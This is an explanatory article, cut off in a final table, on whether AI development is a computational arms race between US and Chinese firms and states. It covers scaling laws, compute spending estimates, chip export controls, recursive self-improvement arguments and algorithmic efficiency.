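# Is AI development a computational arms race? Computing power, and AI itself, as sources of advantage

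## What does it mean to call AI development a computational arms race?

"AI arms race" is a common name for the competition among companies and between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. The word "computational" emphasises one input, the computing power that developers need to create and run AI systems. In American politics, the phrase usually accompanies calls to move faster. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the commission alongside President Donald Trump's claim, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

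The phrase "computational arms race" combines two claims. The compute claim is that the actor with the most computing power wins. The feedback claim is that strong AI helps its owner build stronger AI, so access to AI is itself an advantage. Either could be true without the other. If only the compute claim holds, the winner is whoever can pay for and obtain the most hardware. If only the feedback claim holds, a small group with a good early system might build a growing lead over richer rivals.

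### How developers make and run a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights using data and feedback. A language model starts with weights close to random. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of these steps, developers train the model further on worked examples, on ratings of its answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check.

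*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 report by Ben Buchanan, who later joined the Biden administration, describes how OpenAI built the text generator GPT-3. The report was published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI's engineers assembled almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes. They then trained a model with about 175 billion weights on high-performance computers for days. Readers found some of its text convincingly human.

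Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or do work. Training produces the weights once, but the computing needed for inference grows with every user and task. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training, which is why many companies keep the weights private and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability at a given date, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear.

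Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, or by the number of chips and how long they run. Either measure can be converted into the other if the chips' speed is known. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> in a day, and 10,000 such chips running continuously for 100 days perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The actual total is lower, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

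By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token of text, and running it takes two. On that rule, GPT-3 needed about a trillion operations for every token it trained on. A thousand tokens would take a quadrillion, so the "quadrillions of calculations" in the CSET account are a figure of speech rather than a measurement.

Training and inference run on computer chips. *Computational Power and the Social* (2018) pointed out early that the chips and their design affect the speed of both. Developers keep the chips in data centres, large buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections to one another.

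### Who competes

Several kinds of actor take part:

- **AI companies** train the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American; DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese.
- **Chip makers** supply the hardware. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them.
- **Cloud providers** such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and rent out the use of them.
- **States** pay for research, buy AI for their armed forces, write the rules, and decide which chips may cross their borders. The Biden administration restricted the export of advanced chips to China.

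The roles overlap. Google trains models, designs chips and rents out computing power. A company's interests also differ from its government's. Nvidia, for example, earns money from foreign customers whom Washington may want to keep short of chips. In CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, technology-policy analyst James Lewis stresses that dozens of private actors are building AI for profit. "The United States is ahead" is therefore shorthand for the position of a few competing firms.

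### The claim that compute decides

In a report for CSET, Buchanan summarizes machine learning in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Computer scientists had long divided the subject into these three parts. Buchanan named them the AI triad and offered the triad to policymakers as a way to think about national power.

In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, whose opening CSET reprints, he observed that commentators endlessly compared data to oil and gave algorithms equal attention, but treated the third part, compute, as a boring commodity. He attributed this neglect to everyday life, where few people know how fast their laptop is because it is fast enough. AI systems, however, perform trillions or quadrillions of calculations as they learn, and without fast processors progress stops. He judged that China did well in both data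 and algorithms, so he saw advanced chips as a point of leverage between nations.

That argument shows only that compute is necessary, and the compute claim requires more. Data centres also need electricity, but electricity decides the contest only if some competitors can get much more of it than others. Unlike the rest of the triad, chips cannot be copied. A rival can copy a dataset or a published method at almost no cost, but one that wants 10,000 more chips has to buy, rent or build them.

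Policymakers no longer neglect compute. The New Lines Institute says many of them now believe that advanced AI will come from scale, first through larger models and datasets, and then through more computing when the model produces its output. Researchers have fitted curves, known as scaling laws, relating scale to performance.

Lewis rejects the conclusion in his CEPA essay, arguing that hardware is not a chokepoint because a competitor can combine a larger number of weaker chips or find workarounds in software. Much of this dispute depends on algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability with the methods available at the time. If efficiency improves quickly and the improvements spread, a rival can match last year's best results with a fraction of the chips. But the leader can use the same improvements and may gain more from them on a bigger cluster.

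Buchanan himself has since made a much weaker claim than "the most compute wins". In a late-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, he argued that a lead in compute gives the United States time but not safety, and that the lead disappears unless the country also builds energy capacity, enforces its rules and gets its own government to use AI well.

### The claim that AI builds AI

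The feedback claim predates the industry. The British statistician I. J. Good gave it its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The philosopher David Chalmers examined it in *The Singularity* (2010) and added a premise that Good had left unstated, that people design the first ultraintelligent machine. With that premise, the argument runs as follows.

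1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than any person can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer still, and the step repeats.

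Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". The term now means a period in which this feedback makes AI progress accelerate by itself.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already sketched a more practical version. He proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further cost, a baby Newton. Its builders would educate it, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, though he thought this unlikely. In a note appended to the article, an editor added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very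 good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

Good's dates were wrong, but this doesn't affect his argument, which only concerns what happens once such a machine exists. The argument's weaker point is how much each machine improves on the last. If the first new machine gains 10 points on some scale of ability and each later gain is half the previous one, every machine is better than the one before it, but the total gain never passes 20 points. Chalmers notes that the argument also needs a notion of intelligence that can rank different systems, and he lists obstacles he calls defeaters, such as a disaster, a lack of desire to continue, or a deliberate decision to stop the research.

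A related argument concerns speed. Suppose that human-level AI systems design computer chips, and that two years of their work double the speed of the chips they run on. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months, so an infinite sequence of doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers says that physics rules out an infinite sequence, but he sees no reason to think human thought is anywhere near the physical limit. He also judged in 2010 that software, not hardware, was the main bottleneck on the way to AI. He wrote before the great increase in the scale of training, so his judgement is weak evidence about whether software is still the main bottleneck.

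Good assumed a machine that does all of the design work, but most claims today are about AI that does only part of it. AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, includes choosing problems, writing code, running experiments, preparing data and interpreting results, and an AI system may do some of these well and others badly. The term recursive self-improvement covers any case in which AI contributes to better AI, which then contributes more, so it is vague unless the speaker specifies how much of the work the AI does. Rendall and colleagues hold that the early stages are arguably already visible in the role of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own) in AI engineering. Writing a large share of the code is still far short of Good's step 3.

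The same work also describes other feedback loops. AI might improve the design of AI chips or help factories produce more of them. Better AI also attracts investment, which pays for more research and hardware. This last loop runs through the capital market and would operate even if AI systems never wrote useful code.

The two claims are connected because copies of an AI researcher need chips to run on, as do the experiments they propose. An actor with more compute can therefore put more artificial researchers to work. But if those researchers find methods that need far less compute, and the methods leak, a large stock of chips becomes less valuable.

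### What "arms race" adds

An arms race is a contest in which rivals build up military power at an abnormal pace in response to each other. Scholars disagree over how to measure "abnormal", though they often use the growth of military spending. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes the usual mechanism, in which one state fields or demonstrates a new capability and its rivals feel pressure to match it. Writers on AI often use the term more loosely. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, applies it to any situation in which several parties try to be first to develop machine intelligence, with no mention of weapons. Arguments over the phrase tend to mix three separate questions.

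Whether the competitors are racing depends on what they want and how they respond to one another. Rendall and colleagues find a firm belief in the United States that a race with China is under way, but they doubt that China is yet determined to reach superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the stronger claim that the US–China contest for dominance began largely as a Western fiction and that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Talk of a race can also serve other purposes. Senator Ted Cruz used it in 2025 to argue against European-style regulation, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats it as a political tool for doing so. Because a government that believes in a race may start one, the race narrative has its own dangers, which Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) assess alongside those of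 an actual race in *An AI race for strategic advantage*.

**Does racing benefit the competitors?** Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argues that people can race even when speed does them no good. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she accepts that the competitors say they are racing and are moving fast, but denies that speed is clearly good for them, even on selfish grounds. In an earlier Time article, she compared them to people on thin ice, where anyone who sprints may drown the whole group.

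The disagreement fits into one inequality. Speeding up pays an actor if

Δp × V > Δr × L,

where Δp is the added chance of arriving first, V the value of being first rather than second, Δr the added chance of a disaster, and L what the actor itself would lose in one. The LessWrong entry describes a case in which the winner takes the benefits and the whole world bears the risk. There the inequality can hold for each racer although the group as a whole loses. Grace's point is that it may fail even for the individual, since L includes the racer's own life. Her sprinter has an answer, which is that Bob might run anyway and would run less carefully. How much that answer is worth depends on whether Bob is really about to run, and so on the facts about rivals' intentions.

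**Is the contest military?** *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, and Lewis calls it a software tool, not a weapon. But civilian technology can still affect the balance of power. The same 2021 article notes that Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62% in 1900, and that by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and so undo its nuclear deterrent, though Rendall and colleagues report that others expect countermeasures to prevent this. AI development could therefore be a commercial race with military consequences, which is different from a build-up of arms.

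### What each claim requires

For the compute claim to hold, several things have to be true together:

- More compute has to produce better models, or more useful work from the same models, by a margin that matters to customers or governments.
- Rivals with less compute must be unable to close that margin with better algorithms or better data.
- Chips, and the power to run them, have to stay scarce enough that a determined rival cannot simply acquire as many.

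The feedback claim depends on different conditions. AI must speed up AI R&D as a whole, and a faster programmer helps little if the team then waits weeks for an experiment to finish. The gains must also continue as the remaining problems get harder, or each will be smaller than the last, as in the series of 10, 5 and 2.5.

Even then, AI that speeds up everyone's research equally gives nobody an advantage. To gain one from the feedback, an actor has to use stronger models than its rivals can, or use them sooner. It also has to slow diffusion, the spread of capabilities and methods to other actors. Diffusion can happen through publications, departing staff, stolen weights or distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. A lead is how far the first actor is ahead of a follower, usually given in months. If the strong form of the feedback claim is right, the lead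 should grow over time.

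## How much advantage does computing power give?

Much of the evidence that more compute makes better models comes from scaling laws. The best-known one is the work of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* they trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this formula to the results:

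L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become, because text is partly unpredictable. Of the other two terms, one shrinks as N grows and the other as D grows. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the compute is C ≈ 6ND, and a developer with a fixed budget has to trade model size against the amount of data.

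In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the curve reported by Hoffmann and colleagues matched it poorly. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, compared with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents of a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Chinchilla, the model that gave the formula its nickname, has 70 billion weights. DeepMind trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. On the corrected fit, its limited size adds 0.08 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.075, bringing the total loss to about 1.97. If the developer had ten times the compute and split the increase evenly, N and D would each grow by √10, or about 3.16 times. The size term would fall by a factor of 3.16<sup>0.348</sup> ≈ 1.49 and the data term by 3.16<sup>0.366</sup> ≈ 1.52. Each would be about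 a third smaller (the original exponents give 32% and 28%), and the loss would be 1.92.

Each tenfold increase in compute removes a third of the remaining reducible loss, and halving that loss takes nearly 50 times the compute. Only very large differences in compute therefore matter much in a race. A rival with half the leader's compute has a reducible loss about 13% higher, while one with a tenth of it has a reducible loss about 50% higher. The formula doesn't measure usefulness, however. A model with slightly lower loss may be able to do a task that the previous model failed at, or it may show no improvement that a customer would notice.

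### What has changed since 2022

The formula describes pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have put far more compute into post-training, the stage that follows. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers used it to build reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These steps also increase the compute needed for inference. A model that writes 10,000 tokens to reach an answer uses roughly 100 times the compute of one that replies in 100.

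According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, most language models had until then received about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. With new post-training methods, tripling post-training compute improved performance at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. A developer could match the old performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though this estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

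Post-training can't keep delivering gains for so little compute for long. One estimate in the same analysis is that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of the pre-training budget, it would equal that budget after eight months. Each further increase would then take as much compute as enlarging the whole training run.

### What companies spend compute on

AI companies have to divide their chips among experiments, final training runs and users. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, using press reports of figures the company had shown to investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on inference. The final training runs for the models it released cost only about $500 million of the R&D total, or about 7% of all its compute spending. The rest of the R&D total went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research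 and models that were never released.

These numbers are approximate. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the last quarter. They also listed $1 billion of research compute as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years and doubled the figure. For GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, Epoch multiplied a guessed number of chips (40,000 to 100,000) by a guessed duration (90 to 165 days) and an hourly price per chip ($1.50 to $3). The low values give a total of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion.

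Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since supplied better data by disclosing their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, against 9.6% for OpenAI. Denain and Wu had expected followers to have higher shares, since a follower can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments. Only MiniMax fits this, and most of its difference disappears if its video models are left out of the final runs. The gap in scale is much clearer. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute, compared with $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai.

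Experiments take so much compute because developers test ideas on small models, check whether the gains hold as the models grow, and only then commit to a large run. A company with more chips can test more ideas at once and at larger scale. It also has to serve its customers, and their share is growing. OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about equally to R&D and to inference, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports from published figures. Inference brings in the revenue that pays for more chips, but every chip that answers customers' questions is unavailable for research. (Inference can also do research work, a use that belongs to the feedback claim.)

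### Does the largest training run win?

GPT-5 fits poorly with the claim that more computing power gives an advantage. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But Epoch AI concludes that the final training run for GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI's comparison is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model.

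Epoch illustrates the reason with round numbers. Suppose OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training would match that performance with $20 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, time and training tasks than it had, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

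GPT-5 is good evidence against the idea that the biggest training run produces the best model. It is weaker evidence against compute as an advantage, because the total compute behind it, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A shortage of compute for experiments was also one reason GPT-5's final training run was small. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once developers had learned to apply post-training at scale.

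Comparing companies is another test. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five American developers used at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
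| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The quality of their models doesn't follow this order. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), written in May, ranks DeepMind behind both OpenAI and Anthropic in agentic coding, although DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic. Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and was still trying to catch up. The compute estimates overlap, and the sample is only five companies. Still, when competitors are within a factor of two or three of one another, methods, staff and choice of product seem to matter at least as much as chips, which is roughly what the scaling law implies.

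Companies can also trade compute. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company with few chips but many customers can thus get many more chips if someone is willing to sell. Compute is therefore partly a result of commercial success, so a correlation between compute and good models would overstate how much the compute contributed.

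### How much compute exists in late 2026

When Epoch AI wrote about GPT-5 in 2025, the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. Evidence on closed models has been thin since then, so the trend for 2026 is uncertain. Data-centre capacity is easier to observe. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025, the last of which is enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch calculates that the company's computing power grew about 17-fold over those two years, faster than its power supply, because newer chips do more with each watt.

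By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, triple the total a year earlier. Perhaps 12 to 16 million were already in operation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of those in operation and that the five developers in the table together used less than half. Much of the rest probably ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and open-weight models.

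A few companies pay for most of the construction. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' combined capital spending at $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026, as counted after the first quarter, at about $725 billion. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, later raised their plans. Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists Colossus 2 as the largest operating data centre by power, at about 946 megawatts.

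The most careful count of national shares is already old. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) put the United States at about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset in March 2025 and China at about 15%. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and it assigned machines to countries by physical location. Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's share, so the figures may understate the computing power Chinese developers could use.

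The leading companies' computing power can't grow faster than the rest of the industry's forever. If two of them hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their stock every year while the world's triples, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, global chip production will limit their growth. To keep up fourfold growth, capital spending would then have to more than double each year from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

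Memory is one of the physical limits. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. An Nvidia H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so it can go through a model with 70 billion one-byte weights about 70 times a second. It can therefore write at most about 70 tokens a second for a single user, although its arithmetic units could handle thousands. Operators get around this by answering many users with each pass through the weights, but keeping track of every conversation takes more memory. Reasoning models and reinforcement learning make the problem worse because both generate a lot of text. AI chips therefore need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

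Electricity is the other limit on computing power. OpenAI's figures imply about 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and 1.1 in 2025. A rival that can get only older or less efficient chips needs more power for the same work. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so it can more easily power inefficient chips, while American companies have good chips but often wait for a grid connection. Scarcity has already raised the hourly price of renting a chip, which rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

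### Why governments try to withhold chips

Rivals can't copy chips the way they copy ideas, and governments can track and withhold chips more easily than ideas. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) list the properties that make compute a convenient target for policy. It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a noticeable amount of power. It is excludable, because a government can stop a shipment and a chip can be in only one data centre at a time. It is also quantifiable, in chips or in operations per second. The supply chain is also very concentrated. Besides Nvidia and TSMC, it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon.

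These properties weaken once the chip's owner rents it out. The owner can sell an hour of computing to a customer on another continent without moving any hardware, so customs officers have nothing to inspect.

### How the export controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sending advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them, and certain chipmaking equipment to China. The rules also cover many chips made abroad, because the factories that make them depend on American technology. Nvidia responded with chips for the Chinese market, the A800 in November 2022 and the H800 in 2023, which kept the arithmetic speed of the A100 and the H100 but had slower connections between chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the thresholds in October 2023 to cover both chips. The bureau's *Foreign-Produced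 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more types of equipment.

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. An exporter needs a licence for a chip over the threshold, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy. The government nearly always refuses under a "presumption of denial" but may agree under "case-by-case review".

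President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This chip matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second to case-by-case review, which covered the H200 but not Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test samples first. Routing the chips through the United States also allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff.

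In July a US commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, wrote that each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese processors. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

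If that count is right, the chips held at the border equalled SpaceXAI's entire stock at the end of 2025. But the count is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips (the H200's generation) that Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, while an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Either most of the sales fell outside that quarter or there were fewer chips in Hong Kong.

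On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped these shipments (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). So in early December 2026 the H200 licensing policy still existed, but Nvidia, its main beneficiary, was no longer using it.

The rules on renting computing power have tightened too. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. A rule in force since 19 November reverses this for AI chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies based in China or other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. Sites linked into a single pool count together. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,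 Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts to serve such customers.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Running for 100 days at 35% of their peak speed, they would perform about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, took five to twenty times as many. The limit therefore allows experiments and small models but not a frontier training run. The limit may not survive in its present form, though. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had itself asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently assuming that it lacked the authority.

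Congress was close to adding more restrictions. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to put three bills, none of them yet law, into the annual defence act. The AI Overwatch Act would block Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, the Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the Match Act would restrict chipmaking equipment from allied countries.

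### Have the controls worked?

The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that the export controls hinder them. They have rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which would make little sense if they could install the same chips in their own buildings. Smuggling suggests the same. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on 1 December that some of its chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. But each successful workaround also weakens the controls, and nobody has a reliable count of the chips involved.

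The investment bank Jefferies expected the new rule on renting to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be a great deal of compute, even if only part of it was meant for Chinese users. Nvidia's finance chief answered that the rule would not affect total revenue, because the company has a backlog of other buyers. If she is right, the chips denied to Chinese companies will go to their competitors, which will widen the gap more than the loss of those chips alone.

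Beijing's refusal of the H200 is harder to interpret. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, said China had largely declined the deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. If Beijing believed that the country with the most compute this year would win the race, it would probably not have turned down hundreds of thousands of good chips. Perhaps it judged that its companies could rent better ones abroad, which was still possible at the time. Or it may care more about having its own chip industry in five years than about having better models now.

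That second possibility is the main argument against the controls. Keeping Nvidia out gives Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, a protected home market where it can grow and improve, and James describes Chinese chips as already taking over that market. The argument is weaker than its supporters claim. Beijing was restricting Nvidia's sales even when Washington allowed them, so Huawei would probably have had much of its protection anyway. The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, which limit how many good chips China can produce, may therefore matter more than the ban on finished chips.

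The quality of the models doesn't settle the question either. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models like those of DeepSeek, known for its cheap training runs, as "not too far behind in quality". This could mean that the controls have failed, or that Chinese companies would be level or ahead without them. The spending of MiniMax and Z.ai doesn't show which is true, because both companies are small and might have bought few chips even without the controls.

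## Can better algorithms or data make up for less compute?

Chinese developers have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models are not far behind. Algorithmic efficiency probably explains part of this. A method that reaches the same result with half the compute helps a developer as much as doubling its stock of chips. How far efficiency can offset a shortage of compute depends on how fast it improves and whether the improvements help small developers as much as large ones.

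### How fast efficiency improves

Efficiency is hard to measure because new models usually combine better methods with more compute. To separate the two, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard collections of text. In the scaling law described above, they multiplied the number of weights and the number of training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the publication date. A later model then behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text. The product of the two factors is the gain in efficiency.

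In Ho and colleagues' best fit, the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months, a gain of 2<sup>12/8</sup> ≈ 2.8 times a year, usually rounded to three. Their published version gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months, or between 64 and 1.5 times a year. They also found that growth in compute had improved the models more than better methods had. The estimate covers only pre-training and stops before reasoning models appeared, so it is best read as an estimate of past progress.

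A newer estimate uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of its methods. The slope k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same. The estimate of k uses three families of Meta's Llama models because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6 a year. By these estimates, better methods account for a little over half of the yearly improvement in frontier models.

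The weak point is k. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a yearly gain of 4x, while using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20x, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range for the yearly gain is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

Neither estimate isolates followers, who only have to reach a level that someone else has already reached. That is probably easier, because the leader has proved it possible and may have published how. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, notes this distinction in its caveats. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of extreme risks from AI, measured catching up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on a composite index of benchmarks, he found the least training compute any model had needed to reach it, and measured how fast this minimum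 fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold per year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

The rates Scher found at different scores run from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, and some of the trend lines rest on only two models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the sixfold estimate, objected that two models with wasteful training runs, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. He withdrew this objection after Scher left them out and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. But he still argued that the method overstates catch-up progress, because developers are more likely to have tuned newer models to the benchmarks and because newer models often use more compute at inference. Even so, he thought the threefold estimate was too low, and both men thought a drop of about 13-fold was likely over the following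 year.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares all of these estimates. Its author, who worked on the threefold estimate, now guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold, but suggests that this guess could easily change.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range | Time to reach today's frontier with a tenth of the compute |
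|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.5–64× | 25 months |
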